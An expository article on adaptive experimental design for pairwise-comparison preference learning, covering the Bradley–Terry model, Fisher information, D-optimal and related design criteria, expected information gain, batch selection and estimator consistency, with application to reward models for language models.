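# Choosing Which Comparisons to Ask: Adaptive Experimental Design, Consistent Estimation and Reward Models

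## Learning preferences from comparisons

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates what people value from the choices they make. In its most common form, a researcher asks a rater to compare two options, records which one the rater prefers, and repeats this with other pairs until a formula can predict the choices. Tasting panels, chess federations and market researchers have long used this method, and developers of large language models now use it to learn which responses people like. Adaptive experimental design is a family of methods for choosing the next comparison based on the answers so far, in the hope of learning the same amount from fewer questions.

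### Why comparisons, and what they cost

According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a core reason the method works for language models is that people can tell a good response from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. People use rating scales differently, so if they instead scored each response out of five, one rater's four might be another's three.

In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The tasks included guessing ages from photographs and judging search results. Each task had 100 workers, randomly assigned either to compare items or to score them. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks, with median times between 44% and 73% of those for scoring. After the researchers converted the scores into choices, comparing also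 had a lower error rate in six tasks. For the areas of circles, for example, the error rate was 6% for comparing and 17% for scoring. Comparing had a slightly higher error rate (44% against 42%) in a task about advertising taglines, which had no right answers, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, also kept the people constant. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, judged 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the counts. Comparisons ranked the paintings but could not show how good any of them was on an absolute scale.

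The main drawback of comparisons is their number, as the gap between 45,900 and 3,750 suggests. Fifty paintings make 1,225 possible pairs, and 1,000 options make 499,500. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human-labelled preference sample costs $1.30 to $1.55, based on an earlier project's crowdworker bill divided by the number of samples it produced. At $1.30 each, a single answer for every pair of 1,000 options would cost about $650,000. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference-data curation project, gives a lower range of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Each pair took a trained annotator between ten seconds and five minutes, and fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over roughly nine months. Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as small. Using a language model as the rater costs far less, at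 1 to 2 cents per pair according to *Human or Synthetic?*, so the case for choosing comparisons carefully is strongest when the raters are people.

The answers are also noisy. Banerjee and colleagues had two members of their team label the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. The two agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summary comparisons, while random answers would agree on about half. A single answer is therefore weak evidence, and the analyst needs a model of how often a rater will pick each option.

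### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the most widely used preference model in 1952. In their original version, as Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, present it, every option has a positive strength π, and

P(A preferred to B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 three times in four. Logarithms give a handier form. Write s = ln π for an option's score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Then

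P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B).

If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A's chance rises to 73% if its score is 1 point higher than B's, 88% if it is 2 points higher, and 95% if it is 3 points higher.

Separate scores are fine for a league of twenty chess players. They are no help with an option that nobody has compared yet, and a language model can produce endless new responses. The remedy is to describe each option by a list of features φ and to make its score a weighted sum of them, θᵀφ, so that the weights θ are the only unknowns. Subtracting the second description from the first gives the feature difference x = φ_A − φ_B, and the model becomes

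P(A preferred to B) = σ(θᵀx).

Suppose two features describe a summary, its number of correct facts and its number of sentences, and a rater's weights on them are 0.8 and −0.2. Summary A has two more correct facts and three more sentences than summary B. Then x = (2, 3), θᵀx = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, and the rater picks A with probability 73%. The version with separate scores is the special case in which each option has its own feature, so x has a 1 in A's place, a −1 in B's place and zeros elsewhere.

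This is logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with x as the predictor and no intercept (the constant b that the ordinary version adds to θᵀx). The model omits the intercept because the labels A and B are arbitrary. Swapping them turns x into −x, and the probabilities that A and B win still add up to one because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). With an intercept they would add up to σ(θᵀx + b) + σ(−θᵀx + b), which equals one only if b is zero. An intercept does make sense when position matters, as in a taste test where the first sample may have an advantage. Butler and Whelan discuss an extension of the model with an "order effect" whose logarithm serves as the intercept.

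The formula uses only the differences between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as 102 and 101. More answers cannot determine the constant added to every score, so the analyst fixes it by convention. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) sets one score to zero. Shah and colleagues make all the scores sum to zero, and *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends that choice because it minimises the total variance of the estimated scores. Either convention works only if the comparisons link all the options. If raters compare red wines only with reds and white wines only with whites, each group has its own undetermined constant.

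In the linear form, any feature that has the same value for both options drops out of x, so the data provide no information about its weight. More generally, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that comparisons can identify only differences in reward. With language models, raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt, so anything that depends only on the prompt cancels. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

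### Likelihood and estimate

Let yᵢ be 1 if the rater chose the first option in comparison i and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ = σ(θᵀxᵢ). If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Read as a function of θ, that product is the likelihood:

L(θ) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ^(yᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ).

Its logarithm is easier to handle, and simplifies to

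ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ [ yᵢ θᵀxᵢ − ln(1 + exp(θᵀxᵢ)) ].

The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the θ at which ℓ is largest, in other words the weights under which the recorded answers are most probable. To find it one follows the gradient,

∇ℓ(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢ.

Each term of the gradient is a residual, the answer minus its predicted probability, multiplied by the feature difference. Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explains the gradient in terms of surprise: the less probable a result was under the model, the more it changes the scores. At the MLE the terms sum to zero. If each option has its own score, this means that each option's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts. The solution generally has no closed formula, but ℓ is concave, so every local maximum is global, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size will converge to a maximum if one exists.

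Sometimes no finite estimate exists. If A beats B every time, a wider gap between their weights always fits the data better, so the estimated gap is infinite. Butler and Whelan cite L. R. Ford's 1957 proof that the estimates are all finite exactly when nobody can split the options into two groups such that the first group won every comparison between them. An adaptive rule meets this problem immediately, since the MLE is infinite after one answer. A common remedy is to subtract from ℓ a small penalty on large weights, which keeps the estimate finite but pulls it towards zero.

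### What one answer is worth

If ℓ has a sharp peak, values of θ a little way off fit the answers much worse, and the data pin θ down well. If the peak is flat, many values fit almost equally well. Fisher information measures this sharpness. It is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, with the sign reversed so that a sharper peak gives a larger number:

I(θ) = E[ −∇²ℓ(θ) ].

For a single comparison the derivation takes two differentiations. The log-likelihood is yθᵀx − ln(1 + exp(θᵀx)). Its gradient is (y − p)x. The slope of σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), so differentiating again and reversing the sign gives p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The answer y has dropped out along the way, which means that taking the expectation changes nothing, and

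I(θ) = p(1 − p) xxᵀ.

For a set of comparisons chosen in advance, the information is the sum of such terms.

The first factor, p(1 − p), is largest when the options are evenly matched, at 0.25, and falls to 0.0475 when one of them wins 95% of the time. The second, xxᵀ, grows with the distance between the two descriptions. When one factor is large, the other is often small, because options that differ a great deal tend to have an obvious winner. For models that give each option a separate score, *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) uses the information matrix to bound the estimation error, because the matrix reflects both which pairs are compared and how evenly matched they are.

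The matrix xxᵀ also determines the direction in which a comparison gives information about θ. In the example of the two summaries, the information is about 0.197 times a matrix with rows (4, 6) and (6, 9), whose determinant is zero, so the comparison measures only the combination 2θ₁ + 3θ₂. A thousand repeats would give a precise estimate of that combination but would not show whether the rater likes facts a lot and dislikes length a lot, or is nearly indifferent to both. Distinguishing these cases requires a comparison whose x points in a different direction.

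In the simplest case, there is a single pair with x = 1, so θ is the gap between the two scores. If raters compare the pair 100 times and A wins 73, the gradient is 73 − 100σ(θ). This is zero where σ(θ) = 0.73, so the MLE is ln(73/27) ≈ 0.99. The information at this estimate is 100 × 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 19.7. The standard error, the typical size of the estimate's error, is one over the square root of the information, or about 0.23. An approximate 95% interval for θ runs from 0.55 to 1.44, which corresponds to a chance of winning between 63% and 81% for A.

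That is a wide range for 100 answers. Halving the standard error would take 400 answers, which at $1.30 each raises the cost from $130 to $520. If A had won 95 of the 100 comparisons, the information would have been only 4.75 and the standard error 0.46.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers of language models use the same likelihood on a much larger scale, in a procedure that Liu and colleagues describe. The developers collect raters' choices between pairs of responses. They then take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single score, and train the network to increase the Bradley–Terry likelihood of those choices. The resulting network is called a reward model. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains another language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving far from where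 that language model started.

If the developers train only the new output layer, the reward is again linear in φ, which is now the output of the rest of the network. For LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model from Meta, φ has 4,096 entries. Each comparison gives information about one direction, so the information matrix needs at least 4,096 comparisons before it can cover every weight.

### Fixed and adaptive designs

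In a fixed design, the experimenter chooses which pairs to ask about, and how often, before seeing any answers. This choice alone greatly affects the error. For d options and n comparisons, Shah and colleagues showed that the worst-case squared error is of order d²/n when raters compare every pair equally often, but at least of order d³/n when the options form a chain and raters compare only neighbours. An experiment with 140 Mechanical Turk workers on each of three tasks broadly supported this result, with the full set of pairs doing best and the chain worst.

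The other part of the information formula is how close the contest is. A fixed list cannot take this into account, because p depends on θ, which is not yet known. An adaptive design uses the current estimate of θ instead and typically chooses the comparison that would add the most information if that estimate were right. For example, after twenty answers that nearly all favour A over C, it would choose a pair whose winner is still in doubt.

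### Consistency, normality and efficiency

According to textbook theory, the MLE is consistent, meaning that as the number of answers grows, the probability that the estimate misses the true θ by more than any given margin shrinks to zero. It also has the stronger property of strong consistency, meaning that the estimate converges to the true θ with probability one.

Asymptotic normality means that √n times the estimation error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance I⁻¹, where I is now the average information per comparison. The 95% interval in the example depends on this property, and consistency alone would not justify it. If an analyst added n^(−1/4) to every estimate, the estimates would still be consistent, because the added term shrinks to zero as n grows. But at 10,000 answers that term is 0.1, while the standard error for the pair in the example would be 0.023,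 so the usual interval would almost always miss the true value.

The Cramér–Rao bound, given in the Stanford course, states that no unbiased estimator can have a variance below the inverse of the total Fisher information. An estimator is asymptotically efficient if its variance reaches that bound as the sample grows. Discarding every second answer would still allow a consistent and asymptotically normal estimate, but with twice the variance achievable from all the answers.

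The standard proofs depend on assumptions about how the data were collected. Butler and Whelan write their likelihood for independent games, and Shah and colleagues require a list of pairs that does not depend on the observations. An adaptive design violates the second assumption and makes the first doubtful. The rater may answer each question independently of the earlier ones, but the question itself depends on the earlier answers. The total information also depends on those answers, so it varies together with the errors in the estimate. An unlucky run of early answers can even lead the rule away from the comparisons that would have corrected the resulting error. Liu and colleagues warn that guarantees for reward models have to account for the dependence that adaptive collection creates. This raises the question of whether the usual theory of the maximum likelihood estimate still holds when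 earlier answers determine later questions.

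## How the next comparison is chosen

Most adaptive designs for comparisons repeat one short cycle. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, set it out for reward models, and it works the same way for wines or chess players:

1. Ask a starting set of comparisons whose feature differences together span every direction.
2. Fit the preference model to all the answers so far, which gives an estimate θ̂.
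3. Use θ̂ to score every comparison in the candidate pool, the set of comparisons that nobody has answered yet.
4. Put the comparison with the highest score to a rater.
5. Add the answer to the data and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The cycle is greedy, meaning it chooses the best next comparison each time without planning ahead. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) justify this in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* by noting that finding the best whole set of questions is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

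The starting set matters because the scores in step 3 use the inverse of the information matrix, which exists only if the feature differences so far span every direction. With k weights, one answer to each of k linearly independent feature differences is still not enough for a finite maximum likelihood estimate, because some θ always fits all k answers as closely as one likes. The designer can keep asking until the answers conflict, or can add a prior, which acts as a penalty on large weights. Stanford's *Action*, a later chapter of the course on preference learning, does the latter. With a normal prior of mean zero and variance one on each weight, θ̂ maximises ℓ(θ) − ½‖θ‖², and the curvature at the maximum is

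Λ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where I is now the identity matrix. This Λ has an inverse before anyone has answered anything. From here on, Λ stands for the information so far, with or without a prior's share.

### The D-optimal gain

The most common score measures how much a comparison would increase the determinant of Λ. The approximate confidence region for θ is an ellipsoid around θ̂, and its volume is proportional to 1/√(det Λ), so a larger determinant means a smaller region. A comparison with feature difference x adds w xxᵀ to the information, where w = p(1 − p). Its gain is

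log det(Λ + w xxᵀ) − log det Λ.

There is no need to compute a new determinant for each candidate. Taking Λ out as a factor gives

det(Λ + w xxᵀ) = det Λ · det(I + w Λ⁻¹xxᵀ).

The matrix w Λ⁻¹xxᵀ has rank one. It multiplies the vector Λ⁻¹x by the number w xᵀΛ⁻¹x, and it turns every vector at right angles to x into zero. Adding the identity raises each eigenvalue by one, so I + w Λ⁻¹xxᵀ has one eigenvalue equal to 1 + w xᵀΛ⁻¹x and all the others equal to 1. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Hence

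det(Λ + w xxᵀ) = det Λ · (1 + w xᵀΛ⁻¹x),

which is the matrix determinant lemma, and the gain is

log(1 + w xᵀΛ⁻¹x).

Stanford's course gives the same formula and points out that it needs only a vector-matrix-vector product per candidate, about k² multiplications.

The weight w is the variance of the 0-or-1 answer. The term xᵀΛ⁻¹x is the approximate variance of θ̂ᵀx, the estimated gap between the two options' scores. The gain is largest when the gap is uncertain and the answer is hard to predict.

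### A question with a predictable answer

In the summaries example, one weight is for correct facts and the other is for the number of sentences. Suppose θ̂ = (1, 0) and Λ = diag(4, 1). The rater seems to like facts and to be indifferent to length, and the standard errors of the two weights are 0.5 and 1. The pool holds three comparisons. One summary has one more fact at equal length in the first, one more sentence with equal facts in the second, and two more of both in the third.

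| x | p | w | xᵀΛ⁻¹x | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.223 |
| (2, 2) | 0.88 | 0.105 | 5 | 0.422 |

The D-optimal rule selects (2, 2) because its answer would shrink the confidence region by 19%, compared with 11% for (0, 1) and 2% for (1, 0). The model predicts the answer to (2, 2) with 88% confidence, but the probability of that answer is 50% if the true weight on length is one standard error below its estimate and 98% if it is one standard error above. The answer therefore helps to distinguish these cases.

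Uncertainty sampling, a popular alternative that Shen and colleagues call entropy sampling, selects the comparison whose predicted probability is nearest to one half. Here it selects (0, 1), which gives about half the gain. In effect, it uses w and ignores xᵀΛ⁻¹x. Another rule in their review maximises the determinant of Σ xxᵀ and ignores the predicted odds. This design can be computed before any answers are collected, but it favours large differences even when one answer is predicted to be much more likely than the other.

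### When even odds are best

The advice to ask where the odds are even is widespread. Stanford's course tells students that comparisons with p near 0.5 contribute most information. To see when this holds, suppose that there is one weight, θ, and that the designer can make x as large as desired. One comparison carries information x²p(1 − p). With u = θx, this equals

u² σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) / θ².

Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 2/u = 2σ(u) − 1, whose positive solution is u ≈ 2.40. The most informative comparison is therefore one that the better option wins about 92% of the time.

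Even odds are the worst choice in this model. Unless θ is zero, p equals one half only when x is zero, which means the two options have identical features and comparing them reveals nothing about the weight. A comparison at p = 0.73 gives 45% of the maximum information, and one at p = 0.98 gives 64%. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which shows little about either player. This is true of extreme cases, but the most informative pair in this model is far from evenly matched.

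The usual advice holds when xᵀΛ⁻¹x is the same for every candidate, because then only w differs. The Stanford course derives it for the Rasch model of school tests, in which a pupil of ability U answers an item correctly with probability σ(U + V). Changing V makes the item easier or harder, but the coefficient of U is always one, so the best item is one the pupil has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Chess players with separate scores are a similar case because every x has the same size, with one 1 and one −1, but the uncertainty about the gap can still differ from pair to pair.

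Some models let the designer have even odds and a large difference at once. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, place items and users in the same space and assume that users prefer nearby items. The probability of a choice then depends on aᵀθ − b, where a is the direction between the two items and b is a threshold set by their positions. If the designer can generate any pair of items, a suitable b makes the odds even for any direction a. Canal and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information from such a question that rises with the uncertainty about the user's position along a, so they also choose the direction of greatest variance. The linear Bradley–Terry model has no separate threshold, so its designer has to trade even odds against a large difference.

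### Other measures of precision

A determinant compresses a whole matrix into one number, and statisticians have defined several alternatives, each with its own letter.

| Criterion | Aim | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| D | Maximise det Λ | Volume of the confidence region |
| A | Minimise the trace of Λ⁻¹ | Sum of the variances of the weights |
| E | Maximise the smallest eigenvalue of Λ | Variance in the least known direction |
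| G | Minimise the largest xᵀΛ⁻¹x | Variance of the least certain score gap |

The A-criterion also has a closed formula. A comparison reduces the trace by w xᵀΛ⁻²x / (1 + w xᵀΛ⁻¹x). In the three-candidate example, all four criteria select (2, 2), which lowers the trace from 1.25 to 0.96, raises the smallest eigenvalue from 1 to 1.36 and cuts the largest variance in the pool from 5 to 3.3.

The D-, A- and E-criteria can select different comparisons. Suppose θ̂ = (0, 0), so all odds are even, and Λ = diag(16, 1). The pool contains (12, 0) and (0, 2). Asking (12, 0) more than triples the information about the first weight, for a gain of 1.18, while asking (0, 2) doubles the information about the second, for a gain of 0.69. The D-criterion therefore selects (12, 0), even though the first weight already has a standard error of only 0.25. The A- and E-criteria select (0, 2), because the second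 weight has a standard error of 1 and accounts for most of the total error.

Because the D-criterion rewards proportional improvements, its ranking does not depend on the units of the features. Measuring length in words instead of sentences can change which comparison the A- or E-criterion selects, but not which one the D-criterion selects. The drawback is that a long, thin confidence region can have a small volume. Canal and colleagues state that in k dimensions the mean squared error is at least k times the k-th root of the determinant of the covariance matrix, so a small volume is necessary for a small error but does not guarantee it.

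Shen and colleagues recommend the D-criterion because scoring a batch by its determinant requires neither the matrix inversion used by the A-criterion nor the list of future predictions used by the G-criterion. The Stanford course suggests w xᵀΛ⁻¹x as a substitute for the E-criterion that takes less computation. However, the D-optimal gain increases with this same quantity, so the substitute always selects the D-optimal comparison. In the last example, it would choose (12, 0), which leaves the smallest eigenvalue unchanged.

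### The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

The D- and G-criteria have different purposes, one to estimate the weights and the other to predict every score gap well. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that they nevertheless have the same solution when the designer plans a whole experiment. A design in this sense is a list of comparisons with a share of the budget for each. If comparison i gets share ξᵢ, the average information is M = Σ ξᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, assuming for the moment that every answer is equally noisy. The theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

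- the design maximises det M;
- the design minimises the largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x over all available comparisons;
- that largest value equals k, the number of weights.

Sagnol (2014), in *Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality*, gives a short proof. The average of xᵀM⁻¹x, weighted by each comparison's share of the budget, is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is k, so the largest value cannot be below k. Moving a little of the budget to some comparison x changes log det M at the rate xᵀM⁻¹x − k. If a design is D-optimal, no such move can increase log det M, so xᵀM⁻¹x is at most k for every comparison, and its largest value is as low as it can be. Conversely, if xᵀM⁻¹x never exceeds k, no small move can improve the design, and because log det is concave, the design is D-optimal.

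The result can be applied to three evenly matched options, A, B and C. With C's score fixed at zero, the comparisons A–C, B–C and A–B have x = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If the designer splits the budget equally between A–C and B–C, then M⁻¹ = diag(2, 2) and xᵀM⁻¹x is 2 for both. For A–B it is 4, which is more than the number of weights, two, so the design is not optimal and A–B should get part of the budget. With a third of the budget on each comparison, all three values are 2 and the design is optimal. Kiefer and Wolfowitz also showed that k(k + 1)/2 + 1 different comparisons are always enough to reach the best determinant, which is 56 for ten weights, however large the pool.

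In the Bradley–Terry model some answers are noisier than others, so one replaces each x by √w x, holding θ constant. The theorem then concerns the largest weighted variance, w xᵀM⁻¹x, and a D-optimal design can leave the unweighted variance of some lopsided gap larger than necessary. The greedy rule selects the candidate with the largest w xᵀΛ⁻¹x, the quantity whose maximum the weighted G-criterion is meant to reduce. Kiefer later extended such tests of optimality to other criteria, including E, and to models in which variance and cost differ between questions, in *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)*. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) generalised optimal designs to questions that present a list of answers, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*.

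### Designing for an unknown θ

Every w depends on the unknown θ, whereas in ordinary linear regression the information depends only on the chosen x. There are three common ways to handle this dependence for comparisons.

The simplest approach is to compute w as if the current estimate, θ̂, were true. Shen and colleagues do this, and so does the cycle above. Another approach is to average the criterion over a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each θ is given the prior and the answers. The most cautious approach is to choose the comparison with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible θ. Statisticians call this a maximin design, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) brings the idea into the Bayesian framework.

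The responses can lead to very different questions. Suppose there is one weight, its current estimate is 1, and its true value is equally likely to be 1/3, 1 or 3. The designer can choose any x. The table shows the x that each response selects and how much information that x would yield for each true value. Averaging is done on the logarithm of the information.

| Response | x | θ = 1/3 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
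|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug in θ̂ = 1 | 2.40 | 1.23 | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Average | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.020 |
| Worst case | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.049 |

Plugging in the estimate is best if the estimate is right. But if the true weight is 3, the selected comparison is so lopsided that its answer gives less than a tenth of the information that x = 0.80 would have given. The maximin design avoids this, but it loses about two thirds of the available information when the estimate is correct.

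The plug-in rule can recover from a poor estimate, because step 2 replaces θ̂ after each answer and the next scores use the new value. The rule takes little computation and becomes more accurate as θ̂ improves, provided that θ̂ converges to the truth. It is weakest at the start, when θ̂ rests on few answers.

### What the answer changes

A design has to score a comparison before anyone answers it. In this model, the score does not require averaging over the possible answers, because the information p(1 − p)xxᵀ does not depend on the answer. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information*, show that the same is true of generalised linear models in their standard form, a family that includes logistic regression. They conclude that, under the Gaussian approximation, a designer who already knew all the answers would score the candidates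 exactly as one who did not.

The answer still affects later choices because it moves θ̂. In the worked example, the comparison (2, 2) adds 0.105 xxᵀ to Λ at the current estimate, whichever answer the rater gives. If the rater makes the predicted choice, one step of Newton's method, the standard way of refitting, moves θ̂ from (1, 0) to about (1.04, 0.16). If the rater makes the surprising choice, θ̂ moves to about (0.71, −1.16), and the rater now appears to dislike length considerably. At this new estimate, the weight w of the comparison just asked is 0.21 instead of 0.105. The weights of all earlier comparisons change too, so a careful implementation recomputes Λ after each refit instead of only adding the newest term.

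This property depends on the logistic curve and on a score that is linear in the weights. Houlsby and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve, for which the observed curvature does depend on the answer. A neural network's score is not linear in all its weights, so many applications treat only the last layer's weights as unknown.

### Expected information gain

The determinant has a second justification, from information theory. Lindley proposed in 1956 to measure an experiment by how much it reduces the experimenter's uncertainty about the parameters. His measure was meant for experiments whose object is to gain knowledge, as opposed to reaching a decision. It uses Shannon's entropy H, which is large for a spread-out distribution and small for a concentrated one. Given data D, the expected information gain of a comparison is

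H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | D, x, y],

the entropy of the posterior now minus its expected entropy after the answer y. As *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* explains, the same quantity emerges if an experimenter issues a probability forecast for θ and receives as a score the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. The expected information gain is the expected improvement in that score.

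If the posterior is approximately normal with covariance Λ⁻¹, its entropy is −½ log det Λ plus a constant. The expected information gain is then ½ log(1 + w xᵀΛ⁻¹x), half the D-optimal gain, so both rules select the same comparison. In the worked example, this approximation gives 0.024, 0.112 and 0.211. Numerical integration over the normal posterior gives 0.023, 0.094 and 0.205, which are close and in the same order. The two rules also agree in the long run. Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, showed that, under conditions that make the estimates converge, repeatedly maximising expected information gain leads to the largest possible determinant of the average Fisher information.

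With little data, half the D-optimal gain can be a poor approximation of the expected information gain. Suppose the example also included a pair of equally long summaries, one with ten more correct facts, so that x = (10, 0). At θ̂ the answer is practically certain, and the D-optimal gain is 0.001, far below the 0.048 for (1, 0). But the posterior still gives a probability of about 2% that the weight on facts is negative, and this question would reveal such an error. Its expected information gain, computed by integration, is about 0.09, four times that of (1, 0). The approximation can also be too high. For x = (0, 10) it is 1.63, although a yes-or-no answer can never provide more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and integration gives 0.56. Kirsch and Gal warn that the normal approximation can be arbitrarily bad, and that researchers who use it in deep learning seldom examine its error.

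Computing the exact quantity from its definition is expensive, because it requires a new posterior for every candidate and every possible answer. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by using the symmetry of information: what the answer reveals about θ equals what θ reveals about the answer. The gain can therefore be written as

H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ],

and both terms need only the current posterior. The first is the uncertainty of the overall prediction. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. They named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because the difference is large when plausible values of θ make confident but conflicting predictions.

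Uncertainty sampling rates two pairs equally if the overall prediction for each is 50%, but their gains can differ. Suppose the summaries in one pair are nearly identical, so every plausible θ predicts 50%. Both terms are then 0.69 and the gain is zero. In the other pair, half the plausible values of θ give the first summary a 95% chance of being preferred and half give it 5%. The overall prediction is again 50%, but the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known is only 0.20, so the gain is 0.49.

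Houlsby and colleagues compared BALD with eight other methods on artificial data, eight classification datasets and three preference datasets. BALD was the best or among the best on all of them. Uncertainty sampling did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between classes, because it kept selecting those points. It matched BALD on many of the real datasets, which suggests that these contained little noise. The preference datasets were numerical regression data converted into pairs, so they provide little evidence about inconsistent human raters. BALD also sometimes did poorly on the first few questions, which the researchers suggested choosing at random.

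All these scores rate a comparison by how much it reveals about θ. A designer who mainly wants good predictions on certain comparisons can instead use the expected predictive information gain, which Kirsch and Gal also analyse, and which ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect those predictions. Stanford's *Action* covers the case where the system must also perform well while it learns. It then makes sense to show options that are probably good and to leave some questions about bad options unanswered.

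### Several comparisons at once

Refitting the model after every answer is impractical when many raters work in parallel or when training takes hours, so the designer selects a batch of comparisons instead. Scoring each candidate separately and taking the top few can fill the batch with near copies of the same question.

Suppose the pool in the worked example contains two different pairs of summaries with x = (2, 2) and a third pair with x = (2, −2), meaning two more facts in two fewer sentences. Each pair has a gain of 0.422, so adding the single scores gives any two of them a gain of 0.844. Using the determinant for the whole batch gives 0.718 for the two pairs with x = (2, 2) and 0.800 for (2, 2) with (2, −2), which separate the two weights better because they vary length in opposite directions relative to facts. Kirsch and Gal attribute the error in some published methods to a shortcut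 that replaces the log determinant with a trace. The trace of a sum is the sum of the traces, so it does not account for any overlap between questions.

Finding the best batch exactly is rarely feasible, as there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 comparisons from 1,000. The usual solution is again greedy. The designer selects the comparison with the largest gain, adds its w xxᵀ to Λ, rescores the remaining candidates and repeats. This takes fewer than 10,000 scores for the batch of 10 and needs no answers along the way, because the information at θ̂ does not depend on them. Expected information gain has diminishing returns, meaning that a question adds less to a large batch than to a smaller one within it. For any measure that has this property and never falls as questions are added, a greedy batch achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee covers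 only information computed from the current model, so the estimate may still be inaccurate if that model is poor.

Shen and colleagues use a faster approximation. They start from the determinant for the entire pool, calculate how much it would fall if each comparison had slightly less weight, and keep the comparisons with the largest effects. A comparison with many near copies in the pool scores lower because the copies provide similar information, but identical comparisons still receive identical scores. The basic rule accounts only for information from the new batch. A "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier answers, so that the new batch does not repeat it. If a batch has fewer comparisons than there are weights to estimate, its determinant is zero unless earlier data or a prior provides information about the missing directions.

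Larger batches bring the design closer to a fixed one. All the questions in a batch are chosen using the same θ̂, so an early error in θ̂ affects all of them before any answer can correct it.

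## When estimates converge although answers steer the questions

Suppose a rule compares A with B and then compares the winner with C. If the second question compares A with C, A must have won the first comparison. The list of questions therefore reveals the first answer, so an analyst cannot rely on the textbook proofs of consistency, which hold the questions fixed and treat the answers as random. Christensen, Stoltenberg and Hjort (2023), in *Asymptotic properties of adaptive designs through differentiability in quadratic mean*, describe the same problem in tests of explosives. Engineers drop a weight onto a sample, note whether the sample explodes, and use the result to choose the height of the next drop.

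The estimate often converges anyway, because once the rule has chosen a question, the new answer depends only on that question and on chance.

### The choice rule cancels

Let Hᵢ₋₁ be everything recorded before comparison i, and let qᵢ be the probability that the rule asks xᵢ given that record. For a rule without randomness, qᵢ is 0 or 1. Multiplying the probabilities of each question and each answer in turn gives the probability of the whole record:

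P(record) = ∏ᵢ qᵢ(xᵢ | Hᵢ₋₁) · pᵢ^(yᵢ) (1 − pᵢ)^(1 − yᵢ).

The rule may use the current estimate θ̂, but θ̂ is computed from the record, so, given the record, qᵢ does not depend on the unknown θ. The logarithm of the product is Σ ln qᵢ + ℓ(θ), where ℓ is the same log-likelihood as for a fixed list of questions. The first term is the same for every θ, so it cancels when two values of θ are compared. The analyst can therefore fit the model as if the questions had been fixed in advance, without reweighting the answers.

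This works only if the choice does not depend on anything outside the record that is related to the answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, but half of those who prefer B skip the question. A then wins 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the recorded answers, and the estimated gap converges to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 instead of the true value, ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

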